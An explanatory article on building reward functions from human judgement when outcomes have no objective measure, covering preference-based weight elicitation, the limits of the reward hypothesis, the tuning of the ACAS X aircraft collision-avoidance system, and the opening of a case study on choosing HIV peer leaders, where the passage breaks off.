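# Reward functions for decisions whose outcomes have no objective measure

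## What a reward function is and how one is built from judgement

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each situation, action or course of events. A system that uses one chooses its actions to make the total reward as large as possible. Engineers use reward functions in reinforcement learning, where a program improves its decisions by trial and error, and in planning methods that compute good decisions from a model of the world. A cost is a negative reward. Games are the easy cases. Mathewson recounts in *The Reward Problem* (2024) that DeepMind's Go-playing program received a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every step before the end.

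Many automated decisions aim at results that no instrument can measure, such as a comfortable journey, a safer community or a good answer to an open question. Designers then build the reward from people's judgements and whatever they can measure. This is called a subjective reward, and the system maximises it in place of the intended outcome, which is the result the designers want. A measurable stand-in like this is called a proxy reward.

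A driverless taxi carrying a passenger across town shows the parts. At any moment the taxi is in some state: its position, its speed, the traffic around it. It takes an action, such as braking or turning left, and the world moves to a new state, partly by chance, since a light may change or a van may pull out. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. One complete trip from kerb to kerb is a trajectory. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of all this, made up of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the system's aim as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards:

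V(policy) = expected value of [R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)]

Here s and a are the state and action at each step. If the taxi loses one point a minute, a 25-minute trip scores −25, and a policy that averages 22 minutes scores higher than one that averages 25. The best policy under this reward will also brake hard whenever braking late saves a second, because the reward doesn't penalize hard braking.

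### Why some outcomes yield no number

Four different obstacles can stand between an outcome and a number, and they call for different repairs.

Sometimes the outcome has several parts and no common scale. A trip takes some minutes, costs some money and carries some risk of a crash. Each part may be measured well, but no instrument converts minutes into risk. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that writing down a single reward presumes that the parts are comparable. They borrow an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang, that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as mass or length. In practice engineers tend to choose the weight of each part by hand and adjust the weights after watching the result. Mathewson describes how Sony's engineers did this for a program that races cars in the video game Gran Turismo.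 They rewarded progress round the track and penalised hitting walls, but the program learned to stay safely behind a fast opponent, so they added a reward for overtaking.

Other outcomes have a number in principle, but it arrives too late or isn't recorded. A trip's data won't show that a passenger got out feeling sick and never booked again. Delay causes trouble even when the final result is beyond dispute. Mathewson reports that when OpenAI trained a program to play the team game Dota 2 on wins and losses alone, it learned about ten times more slowly than it did with a richer reward, and it stalled for a while partway. The richer reward added up many signals from the course of the game, weighted to reflect expert players' opinions of what leads to winning. The usual remedy for delay is to reward something earlier that helps cause the outcome, which works as long as it continues to do so.

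People can also disagree even when each knows exactly what they want. One passenger wants to arrive early and another wants to read without feeling ill, and the designer has to combine their answers. Lambert notes in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his book on training language models with human feedback, that impossibility theorems rule out any method of combining preferences that meets every criterion of fairness at once. People are also inconsistent with themselves, because their preferences shift as they work through a long series of examples and the way a screen displays the options changes what they choose. Better measurement does not resolve these problems, so somebody has to decide whose answers count and how.

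Finally, some qualities exist only in someone's judgement. In February 2025 Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and set the two poems side by side. Anyone can look up who is president, but there is nothing beyond readers' judgement to measure when deciding which poem is better. Even if every reader chose the same poem, their preference would still be the only evidence of its quality. Discomfort in a taxi is partly like this, because an accelerometer can record the jolts but only the passenger can report how unpleasant they were.

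### From objectives to weights

The usual way to build a subjective reward comes from decision analysis, the study of how to structure hard choices. Keeney (1992), in *Value-focused thinking*, argued that people should work out what they care about before they look at their options. He explains in *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, an article in the MIT Sloan Management Review, that alternatives matter only as means to achieve values. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, turned this advice into a procedure for people who don't specialize in reinforcement learning. The designer reduces the task to its fundamental objectives, finds measurable outcome variables to stand for them, and fits a weight to each variable by asking someone to compare pairs of outcomes.

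Reducing the task means listing everything one wants and asking why each item matters. If a passenger wants to avoid traffic because it wastes time, the objective is to minimise time. Shi and Knox work through a drive in this way.

| Wish as first stated | Fundamental objective | Outcome variable |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic, avoid construction | Minimise time | Trip duration |
| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | Minimise cost | Trip cost |
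| Drive safely | Minimise collisions | Peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) |
| Drive smoothly | Minimise passenger discomfort | Passenger's satisfaction score |

Asking "why" also guards against counting the same thing twice. *Asset Management*, in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, gives the example of a pipeline, where fewer operating accidents are a means to fewer deaths and less environmental damage. An evaluation that scores accidents alongside deaths and damage counts the same harm twice. Leaving out an objective is probably harder to notice. *Developing Objectives and Attributes* (2007) warns that a complete list takes time, creativity and hard thinking, and Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite research in which firms often used too few criteria when they compared strategies. An objective missing from a reward function has a weight of zero, and the system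 will give up any amount of it for a small gain elsewhere.

The outcome variables, which decision analysts call attributes, come next. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* sorts them into natural, proxy and constructed ones. Minutes are a natural measure of time. Jerk is a proxy for collisions because it tends to accompany them. A satisfaction score is a constructed scale, made up for the purpose. The paper's criteria for a good measure are that it be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Jerk is unambiguous but not very direct, since a car can be jerky without hitting anything and can hit a cyclist while moving smoothly.

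Shi and Knox offer remedies for common difficulties with proxies. If an objective has no measurable proxy, the designer splits it into more concrete parts. If the proxy can't be observed during training, the designer replaces it with something earlier in the chain of causes. If a system could score well on the proxy by unintended means, the designer adds more proxies, so that scoring well on all of them would require something close to the real objective. This last remedy can fail, because a system that optimises a set of proxies hard enough can keep raising its scores after the intended outcome has stopped improving, which is known as overoptimisation.

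The list of candidate variables is often too long, and Shi and Knox add a way to shorten it. They draw the variables as a diagram with arrows from cause to effect and give each a measurement cost. A variable counts as covered if the designer measures it or if all of its direct causes in the diagram are covered. Suppose the diagram shows rough road and hard braking as the only direct causes of discomfort, a sensor for each costs 1, and a passenger survey costs 5. Measuring the two causes covers discomfort at a cost of 2, so the survey is unnecessary. Shi and Knox prove that finding the cheapest cover is equivalent to a standard problem in network theory, cutting a network of pipes at the lowest total cost, which computers solve quickly. The result depends on the accuracy of the diagram. If an overheated cabin also makes passengers miserable but nobody drew that arrow, the cheapest cover leaves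 it out.

There remain the weights. Take a reward with two terms, where discomfort runs on a scale from 0 to 10:

reward = −(w_t × minutes + w_d × discomfort)

Passengers can't say what w_t and w_d are, but they can choose between two trips. Suppose a passenger prefers a trip of 30 minutes with discomfort 2 to one of 20 minutes with discomfort 6. The slower trip must then have the higher reward, so 30w_t + 2w_d < 20w_t + 6w_d. This gives 10w_t < 4w_d, so the ratio w_d/w_t is above 2.5, and one point of discomfort matters more to her than 2.5 minutes of travel. Suppose she also prefers the trip of 20 minutes with discomfort 6 to one of 40 minutes with discomfort 2. Then 20w_t + 6w_d < 40w_t + 2w_d, which gives 4w_d < 20w_t, so the ratio is below 5.

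Only the ratio of the weights matters, because doubling both changes none of these choices. The best next question cuts the remaining range in half. A choice between a trip of 35 minutes with discomfort 2 and the familiar trip of 20 minutes with discomfort 6 shows whether the ratio is above or below 3.75. Five halvings shrink the range from 2.5 to about 0.08. With more than two terms, the range becomes a region in several dimensions, and each answer cuts off part of it. Shi and Knox use existing optimisation methods to choose each cut well, and the number of questions then grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms multiplied by the logarithm of the precision wanted. The trips need not be real, so the procedure can generate whichever pair makes the most useful cut.

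All this depends on some strong assumptions. The reward has to be linear, a weighted sum, so if a third jolt in a minute bothers a passenger more than the first did, the designer has to build that increase into the discomfort variable beforehand. Somebody has to know the causal links. The person answering, whom Shi and Knox treat as an "oracle", has to give answers consistent with one fixed set of weights.

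The demand for consistency looks like the weakest of these in practice. Shi and Knox present it as an advantage that their procedure never produces conflicting answers, since each new question divides the region still under consideration and either answer leaves part of it. But for the same reason, the procedure can't detect a mistake. Suppose the passenger's true ratio is 4.8 and she answers only the question about 3.75 wrongly. The procedure then rules out every ratio above 3.75, so each later answer, though correct, pushes the estimate up towards a limit it can never pass. The paper contains definitions, algorithms and proofs, but no experiments, either in simulation or with people.

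The questions can also be harder than they look. A passenger asked to trade minutes against jerk has to guess how much discomfort a given jerk would cause before she can say how much she minds that discomfort. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (1987) examines this problem, which goes back to a 1976 book by Keeney and Howard Raiffa. One response is to separate questions of fact from questions of value. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* explores a procedure in which the decision maker first models how the measured attributes affect each objective, and then states preferences over the objectives alone.

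### Allowing for noisy answers

People do slip, so most methods for learning a reward from comparisons treat each choice as partly random. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. If R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of two trajectories, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's reward rises relative to the other option's. Let w_t be 0.1 and w_d be 0.4. The trip of 30 minutes with discomfort 2 has a reward of −3.8, and the trip of 20 minutes with discomfort 6 has a reward of −4.4. The difference is 0.6, so the model predicts that the passenger picks the slower, smoother trip about 65% of the time. If both weights were five times larger, their ratio would be the same, but the difference in reward would be 3 and the probability about 95%. The overall size of the weights therefore does matter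 in this model, because it represents how reliably people choose the option with the higher reward.

To fit the weights, a computer searches for the values that make the recorded answers most probable. An answer that doesn't match the others lowers the fit slightly but doesn't rule out any set of weights. Some designers keep a probability for every possible set of weights and update it with each answer. Engineers took this Bayesian approach in aircraft collision avoidance.

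Noise even adds information. If 65 of 100 passengers prefer the 30-minute trip to the 20-minute one, and 60 of 100 prefer the 20-minute trip to the 40-minute one, the two percentages together put the ratio very near 4, whereas the two clear-cut answers above placed it only between 2.5 and 5. But the formula treats the 35 dissenters as people who share the majority's taste and chose carelessly. If they are actually in a hurry, the fitted weights describe an average passenger who may not exist, and don't show that passengers disagree.

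*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) comes closest to testing the whole construction, using a related method. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and draft a short list of measurable features. The method then invents trajectories by drawing feature values at random from plausible ranges, collects judgements of which of two is better, and fits the weights. The two trajectories differ in at most two features, to keep the comparison easy. The paper tests the method on simulators of pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, each with a known "true" reward. It scores how closely the learned reward's ranking of 500 simulated trajectories matches the true reward's ranking, with 1 for a perfect match.

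In one set of trials, a language model answered the comparisons after reading a realistic description of the goals. On an insulin task that put health risks first, the learned reward scored 0.85, against 0.27 when a language model wrote a reward function directly from the same description. On one of the traffic tasks, the comparisons did worse than direct writing, which scored only 0.27. These are averages of three runs, some with wide error bars. The results are encouraging for comparisons as a technique, but no person answered any of the questions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave testing with people to future work, and say they do not know whether people can reason sensibly about imagined trajectories that may be physically impossible. The scoring also needed a true reward to compare against, which doesn't exist where outcomes have no objective measure.

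### What a reward can and cannot express

These methods all rest on the reward hypothesis, a general claim by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them, and shows that the hypothesis is true if and only if five conditions all hold.

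- Completeness: any two histories get a verdict, even if the verdict is indifference.
- Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between apple and chocolate to the same toss between banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if the banana ranks between the apple and the chocolate, some weighting of the coin makes the toss between apple and chocolate exactly as good as the banana.
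- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends on that step alone.

The first four are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee a number for every complete history. The fifth allows that number to be split into rewards for single steps, each computed without reference to earlier steps. Real goals can violate these axioms. Someone who thinks justice and mercy cannot be ranked against each other violates completeness, and some forms of caution about risk violate independence. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) reaches a similar result in a different way and adds a case where the hypothesis holds trivially. If the goal is to follow one particular policy, a reward of +1 for each action that matches it and −1 for any other expresses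 that goal. This is not much use to a designer who does not yet know the right policy.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some simple tasks cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. One of their examples is a grid on which the task is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Another has the same structure as the problem of a commuter who wants to take the motorway one way and the back road the other, in either order. If the motorway earns a on the way out and c on the way home, and the back road earns b and d, then the two acceptable days total a + d and b + c, and the two unacceptable days total a + c and b + d. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the acceptable days cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever the four numbers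 are. In this case, the problem can be solved by adding to the state a record of which road the commuter took in the morning.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment or shows that none exists. They ran it on random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Under nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share of such tasks grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a designer who is unsure where the system will run may have no correct reward to write.

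## Aircraft collision avoidance: penalties weighted by expert preference

Large airliners carry a device that tracks nearby aircraft and, in the last minute before a possible collision, issues an instruction to climb or descend. It is the last layer of protection, after flight planning and air traffic control. Regulators now require the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which the US Congress made compulsory after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 killed 226 people. In 2009 the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), began formal research on a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). Its engineers, many of them at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assigned a penalty to each thing they wanted the system to avoid and had a computer work out when to alert pilots.

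Collisions and alerts are easy to count, but there is no objective measure of how many needless alerts a lower risk of collision is worth. A system that alerted whenever two aircraft came near each other would miss very few collisions, but pilots would learn to ignore it. A system that never gave a false alarm would fail to warn pilots before some collisions. Every design in between gives needless alerts some weight relative to collisions, even if no one has stated that weight.

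### How TCAS decides

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the main steps. The software projects each aircraft's path in a straight line and alerts if the time to closest approach and the expected miss distance are both small. It then simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond, and picks whichever leaves the aircraft further apart. Finally, it issues a resolution advisory, which is the mildest available instruction in that direction that gives enough separation.

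The rules have worked well. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, cite modelling in which TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one of the two aircraft carries it, and about 62 when both carry it and both crews comply. But the rules can fail in encounters that their designers did not foresee. Over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002, TCAS instructed the crew of a Tupolev to climb while the air traffic controller told them to descend. They descended and collided with a Boeing whose crew were following a TCAS instruction to descend. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, switching the Boeing's instruction to a climb would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow it.

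Engineers later added a rule for this situation. Such changes are slow because altering one rule can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 of TCAS took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes.

Most TCAS advisories also come when nothing is wrong. In US monitoring data, 51% came from aircraft passing each other in visual conditions with a planned vertical gap of 500 feet, and another 12% from approaches to parallel runways. Smith (2013) reports in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* that parallel approaches accounted for 92.6% of advisories at San Francisco over one winter. Pilots often switch the advisories off during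 these approaches. Smith adds that pilots who distrust the system may respond more slowly, and that obeying a needless advisory may cause a collision.

Part of the harm from a needless alert is therefore an added collision risk, because such alerts can make pilots trust later ones less. This risk is hard to simulate. In Smith's simulations, the model pilot follows every advisory within a few seconds, regardless of how many false alarms came before.

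### Costs in place of rules

ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process. In ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS on airliners, the state has five parts:

- the difference in altitude between the two aircraft
- the vertical speed of the aircraft that carries the system
- the vertical speed of the other aircraft, known as the intruder
- the advisory now in force
- the time left until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation.

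The last item reduces all the horizontal motion to one number, which keeps the model small enough to solve. Because the state includes the current advisory, the engineers can penalise a change of advisory, just as recording which road the commuter took in the morning made it possible to express the commuter's task.

The actions are the advisories that TCAS already uses, plus the option of issuing none. Some, such as "do not climb", only restrict the pilot. Others are instructions to level off, or to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, which can be strengthened to 2,500. In the model, the intruder's acceleration varies randomly from second to second, with a mean of zero. The pilot's response delay also varies randomly, whereas TCAS uses a fixed delay of five seconds.

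The reward function consists almost entirely of penalties. A near mid-air collision carries a large penalty. Issuing an advisory, strengthening it and reversing its direction carry much smaller ones, and ending an alert earns a small reward. Lepird (2015), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, mentions dozens more rewards and penalties for particular situations.

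Suppose, for example, that the penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.01 for an alert, and that in some encounter the probability of a collision is 0.03 without an alert and 0.005 with one.

cost of staying silent = 0.03 × 1 = 0.03

cost of alerting = 0.01 + 0.005 × 1 = 0.015

The alert is worth giving. With these penalties, an alert reduces the expected total penalty whenever it lowers the probability of a collision by more than 0.01, so the engineers have in effect accepted up to 100 alerts to prevent one collision. If they raised the alert penalty to 0.03, the expected total for alerting would be 0.035 and the system would not alert in the same encounter.

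The system can also wait a second before deciding. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the intruder drifts clear during that second, leaving a collision probability of 0.001. There is a 40% chance that it stays on course, in which case a late alert would still reduce the probability to 0.008. The expected penalty for waiting is 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × (0.01 + 0.008), or 0.0078. This is about half the expected penalty for alerting now, because waiting often makes an alert unnecessary.

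To compare acting now with acting later, the computer needs to know what later states will cost. Dynamic programming finds this by starting at the end. At the moment when the aircraft pass, every state has a known cost, which is 1 if they have collided and 0 if they haven't. The computer steps back one second. For each state and each possible advisory, it averages the costs of the states that may follow, weighted by their probabilities, and adds the cost of the advisory. It keeps the cheapest option and then steps back another second. If J(s) is the lowest expected total cost from state s, and s′ is a state that may follow it, then

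J(s) = the minimum over advisories a of [cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)]

This method covers every possible course of events without listing them, although there are more of them than particles in the universe. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the model has up to 10 million states and that the calculation takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer. It produces a table of about 300 megabytes containing the expected cost of every advisory in every state.

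Plots of simplified versions of the table show some behaviour that nobody programmed. When the two aircraft are flying level at nearly the same altitude, in one region the best action is to delay the alert until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher. This surprised many people who had worked for years on TCAS, the older system, which has no such delay. The table also gives no alert when a collision is so close that no manoeuvre could prevent it, because the alert would incur a penalty without any benefit.

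In flight, the system can't measure the exact state because its sensors are noisy. It keeps a set of possible states with a probability for each. Once a second, it averages the table's costs over these states and selects the advisory with the lowest cost. At this point it also adds some costs that the engineers found hard to build into the model. One discourages descents close to the ground, and another keeps two equipped aircraft from making the same move. The aircraft with the lower identification number chooses first and sends a message such as "do not climb", and the other then adds a large cost to every advisory that would violate it. The engineers compute the table before these costs are added, so its predictions of future cost don't include them.

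### Fifteen months of tuning

The method finds the best behaviour for a given set of penalties, but engineers have to choose the penalties. Holland and colleagues describe how the engineers adjusted them over fifteen months and nine versions of the table. For each version, they simulated ACAS X and TCAS in the same encounters and compared them on safety, operational suitability and pilot acceptability. The safety measure was the rate of near mid-air collisions. Operational suitability covered how often the system alerted during normal flying and how far each advisory departed from what the aircraft was already doing. Pilot acceptability covered advisories that pilots find confusing, mainly reversals and instructions to cross the other aircraft's altitude. ACAS X had to match or beat TCAS on every measure.

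A development team from several organisations then judged the results. It listed what was acceptable and what was deficient, ranked the changes it wanted, and passed the list to the engineers who set the penalties. The team also reviewed hundreds of encounters by hand and tried different versions in a flight simulator. Some of its judgements became explicit tests. For example, it accepted a reversal only if the intruder had manoeuvred after the first alert and created a danger that the system could not have foreseen.

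The first version produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS, including ten in one 21-second encounter. Pilots in that encounter would have heard a rapid series of contradictory orders that did not resolve the conflict. The engineers raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. Unlike a high penalty, an infinite one violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, because no reduction in collision risk can justify a second reversal.

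The first three versions also alerted less often than TCAS but issued more climb and descend advisories, which are the most disruptive kind. The original cost function gave no weight to the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds. The engineers added a penalty for this difference and raised the general penalty for alerting, and milder advisories replaced many of the climbs and descents.

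| Measure in simulation | First version compared with TCAS | Ninth version compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of near mid-air collision | Lower | 59% lower |
| All alerts | Fewer | 50% or 59% fewer |
| Disruptive climbs and descents | More | 28% fewer |
| Reversals | Nearly five times as many | 65% or 68% fewer |
| Altitude crossings | 54% more | 53% fewer |

Where the table gives two figures, Holland and colleagues report both in different parts of their paper. ACAS X did worse than TCAS on one measure, strengthening its advisories 6% more often. This is because ACAS X starts with the mildest advisory that looks safe and strengthens it if the gap keeps closing, while TCAS more often starts with a strong advisory and weakens it later. The engineers accepted this result even though it breaks their rule that ACAS X should never do worse.

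### Searching for better penalties

Hand tuning is slow because each penalty affects several measures at once. The model inside the Markov decision process is a simplification, so engineers adjust the penalty settings until the simulated behaviour looks right. With an exact model, they could more or less set each penalty to the value people think fair. To test a new setting, they must recompute the table and simulate a very large number of encounters, which Lepird reports took 20 to 25 minutes on 512 computing nodes. A standard genetic algorithm, which derives new settings from the best of the old ones, would have needed about three months for 50 generations of 100 settings.

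Surrogate modelling reduces the number of simulations needed. The engineers test a modest number of settings and fit a smooth function through the results. The function gives each untested setting a predicted score and an uncertainty, which grows with distance from the tested settings. The engineers next simulate the setting with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far. Suppose lower scores are better and the best so far is 0.50. Setting A has a predicted score of 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and setting B has a predicted score of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The expected improvement is about 0.011 for A and 0.031 for B. The engineers therefore simulate B, although its predicted score is worse, because it could be much better than any setting tested so far.

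Smith applied this to parallel runways, which were a weak spot. In the 2012 simulations, ACAS X had issued 10,363 advisories during parallel approaches against 7,580 for TCAS, because the engineers had not included such approaches in the model. They decided to give these operations a separate table, and Smith tuned it. Of the 46 settings in the logic, he picked eight that seemed relevant and kept the five with the largest effects. He scored each combination on 100,000 simulated approaches, using

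score = 0.95 × risk ratio + 0.05 × nuisance alert rate

The risk ratio is the number of near mid-air collisions with the system divided by the number without it. The formula values a cut of one percentage point in the risk ratio as much as a cut of 19 points in the nuisance alert rate. Smith chose this weighting by trying several, from 97.5% on safety down to 80%, and checking the chosen one against his own ranking of the results. The tuned table beat TCAS on both safety and nuisance alerts, but the weighting still depended on one engineer's judgement.

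### What the experts preferred

Lepird set out to get the weights from the people with a stake in the system. He passed each performance measure through a fixed curve based on a target rate and took a weighted sum of the results. To find the weights, he showed experts pairs of complete designs with their simulated performance and asked which they preferred, or whether they were indifferent. The experts compared results such as alert rates, so they didn't need to know about the penalties inside the model.

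His model of the answers assumes that an expert's weights waver. Each time the expert compares two designs, she draws a set of weights at random from around her average and answers consistently with that draw. This differs a little from the Bradley–Terry model, where the noise depends only on the difference in reward. The probability that she prefers design x to design y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ(m / s)

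Here m is the advantage of x at her average weights, s is the standard deviation of that advantage as her weights vary, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose her weights average 0.6 for safety and 0.4 for quiet operation, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If design x scores 0.2 better on safety and 0.2 worse on quiet operation, then m is 0.04 and s is about 0.028, so she picks x about 92% of the time.

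The method is Bayesian and starts from the engineers' own guesses at the weights. It chooses the next question by comparing every available pair of designs and picking the pair whose answer should, on average, leave the least uncertainty about the weights.

Lepird first tested this on a simulated expert with known weights, using 100 random designs and up to 50 comparisons. When the expert made no mistakes, his method of choosing questions came closest to the true weights. When the expert could make mistakes, his method continued to improve, but a rival method that treated the answers as constraints on the weights did hardly better than random guessing. This supports the concern about procedures like Shi and Knox's, which cannot recover from a wrong answer.

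He also ran a small trial on ACAS X with two measures and a real expert. The engineers had begun with a weight of 0.99 on near mid-air collisions and 0.01 on advisories. After several comparisons, the weights became 0.508 and 0.492. The measures were rescaled, so these weights don't mean that the expert cared equally about a collision and an alert. With the original weights, the search had optimized mostly for safety and very little for the alert rate.

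The full exercise tuned eight penalties against twelve measures. Lepird showed five of the best designs to the FAA, the European air traffic research programme SESAR, potential manufacturers and pilots' associations, but not to passengers. He published the numbers but withheld the names of the measures to avoid putting his sponsor's priorities "on public trial". Six of the twelve measures show the pattern.

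| Measure | Weight before | Weight after | Average result before | Average result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.054 | 0.00002567 | 0.00002566 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.093 | 0.000002227 | 0.000002228 |
| 3 | 0.123 | 0.147 | 0.498 | 0.466 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.059 | 0.464 | 0.427 |
| 11 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.126 | 0.012 |
| 12 | 0.050 | 0.232 | 0.0147 | 0.0143 |

The experts had also commented that measures 1 and 2 were better than they needed to be, that 3 and 4 should improve even at the expense of 1 and 2, and that 12 needed work. The algorithm used only their choices between designs, yet these weights all changed in the direction the comments implied, which is good evidence that it inferred their preferences correctly. The new designs did better on measures 3, 4 and 12, and the sponsors were pleased with the balance.

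Lepird warns against reading too much into the last two columns. The second search started where the first had ended, so the results should have improved even with the old weights, and he wasn't able to run that comparison. Measure 11 supports the warning, since its value fell to a tenth even though its weight was halved.

Lepird doesn't report how many comparisons the experts made, but five designs allow only ten different pairs, however many experts answer. The differences between five designs span at most four dimensions, so the answers in this round could fix no more than four combinations of the twelve weights. The rest had to come from the engineers' starting guesses. He repeated the procedure several times with new designs, which would have helped. Even so, the final weights are probably best described as the engineers' judgement, corrected by experts where the designs they were shown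 happened to differ.

### Testing in simulation

Mid-air collisions are too rare to test against, so the engineers built encounter models. Katz and colleagues describe the main US model, which Lincoln Laboratory derived from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One statistical network generates the starting positions and speeds of two aircraft, and another moves them forward step by step. Both preserve correlations in the data, such as the tendency of aircraft at higher altitudes to fly faster.

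Collisions are rare even in simulation. If an event has a probability of one in a billion, a computer has to simulate billions of encounters to estimate it. Importance sampling avoids most of these simulations by generating dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and correcting for this in the count. If a certain encounter happens once in a million in the airspace and once in a hundred in the simulation, each simulated case counts as one ten-thousandth of an encounter. Other programs search for failures directly. Adaptive stress testing, for example, uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely ways the system could fail.

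The simulations count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, as a proxy for actual collisions. This lets the computer treat each aircraft as a point. Fewer than one in ten near mid-air collisions would be an actual collision. Holland and colleagues found a risk ratio of 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X. For every 1,000 near mid-air collisions that would happen with no system, about 36 happen with TCAS and 15 with ACAS X. These include cases that the system itself causes, which fell by half from TCAS to ACAS X.

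The proxy could be misleading if near misses were more likely to be actual collisions under one system than under the other. To cancel ACAS X's advantage, the share of near misses that are collisions would have to be about 2.4 times as high with ACAS X as with TCAS, which seems unlikely.

The alert figures deserve more caution. They come mainly from replaying more than 100,000 real encounters, all recorded because TCAS had alerted. Encounters in which only ACAS X would alert are therefore largely missing, which biases the comparison in favor of ACAS X. The engineers also tuned all nine versions on the same data, so the final comparison was not a test on new data. Separate models of particular procedures and a European encounter model for checking safety gave some protection against both problems.

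### Testing in the air

During development, the team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight-test campaigns. For safety, the crews could fly only patterns that kept the aircraft well apart, so the flights could not show how many collisions the system would prevent. Katz and colleagues say the flights helped the team check and update the simulation tools, learn pilots' views on the alerts, and find several performance problems for the engineers to fix.

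In the operational evaluation that followed, ACAS Xa flew across the United States for nine months in ordinary, unscripted traffic. The flights showed that other parts of the system needed updating, namely the logic for traffic alerts (the earlier warnings that tell pilots to look out for another aircraft) and some of the software that tracks nearby aircraft. The simulations had concentrated on resolution advisories, and much of the tuning had used the older TCAS surveillance.

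ACAS Xa has an international standard and an FAA order on how to build compliant equipment. TCAS is still the system regulators require, and Katz and colleagues expect it to stay in use well after ACAS X is introduced. Their review gives no alert or collision rates for ACAS X in airline service. Both systems broadcast a message whenever they issue an advisory, and the FAA and its European counterpart, EUROCONTROL, monitor such data, so regulators can check the alert rate in service directly.

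The collision rate will take much longer to check. Jet airliners collide in mid-air about once in 650 million flight hours, and the world's jets fly about 75 million hours a year, so there is about one collision every nine years. The latest was between a regional jet and an Army helicopter over Washington in January 2025, and Katz and colleagues say that TCAS performed as intended. If ACAS X halved the rate across the whole fleet, the difference would take decades to show in the accident record.

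## Choosing peer leaders in a social network for HIV prevention

Drop-in centres in Los Angeles offer homeless youth food, clothing, case workers and HIV tests. HIV is up to ten times as common among them as among youth with stable housing, and *Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention in youth* (Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that between 2% and 11% of homeless youth have the virus. One way to encourage safer behaviour is to train a few of the youth as peer leaders, who talk to the others about condoms and regular testing. Training takes a lot of staff time, so a centre can usually train only 15% to 20% of the youth who come in. Public health workers normally pick the most popular ones. These programmes have often worked, but some have failed, and some researchers blame how the programmes chose their leaders.

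A team of computer scientists and social workers, mostly from the University of Southern California and Harvard, built a system called CHANGE to choose the peer leaders. The intended outcome was safer sexual behaviour, but nobody could calculate how a particular group of leaders would affect it. CHANGE therefore maximises a proxy reward, the expected number of youth who receive information about HIV prevention. The team could also check the intended outcome by asking the youth, because sexual behaviour can change within weeks, whereas a change in the rate of mid-air collisions takes decades to show.

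### Counting the people a message reaches

Computer scientists use the term influence maximisation for the problem of picking a few people in a network so that a message reaches as many others as possible. The usual model of how the message spreads is the independent cascade model:

1. At the start, only the leaders know the message.
2. Each person who has just learned it gets one chance to tell each friend, and succeeds with probability p.
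3. Friends who learn it get the same chance with their own friends in the next step.
4. The process ends after a step in which nobody new learns it.

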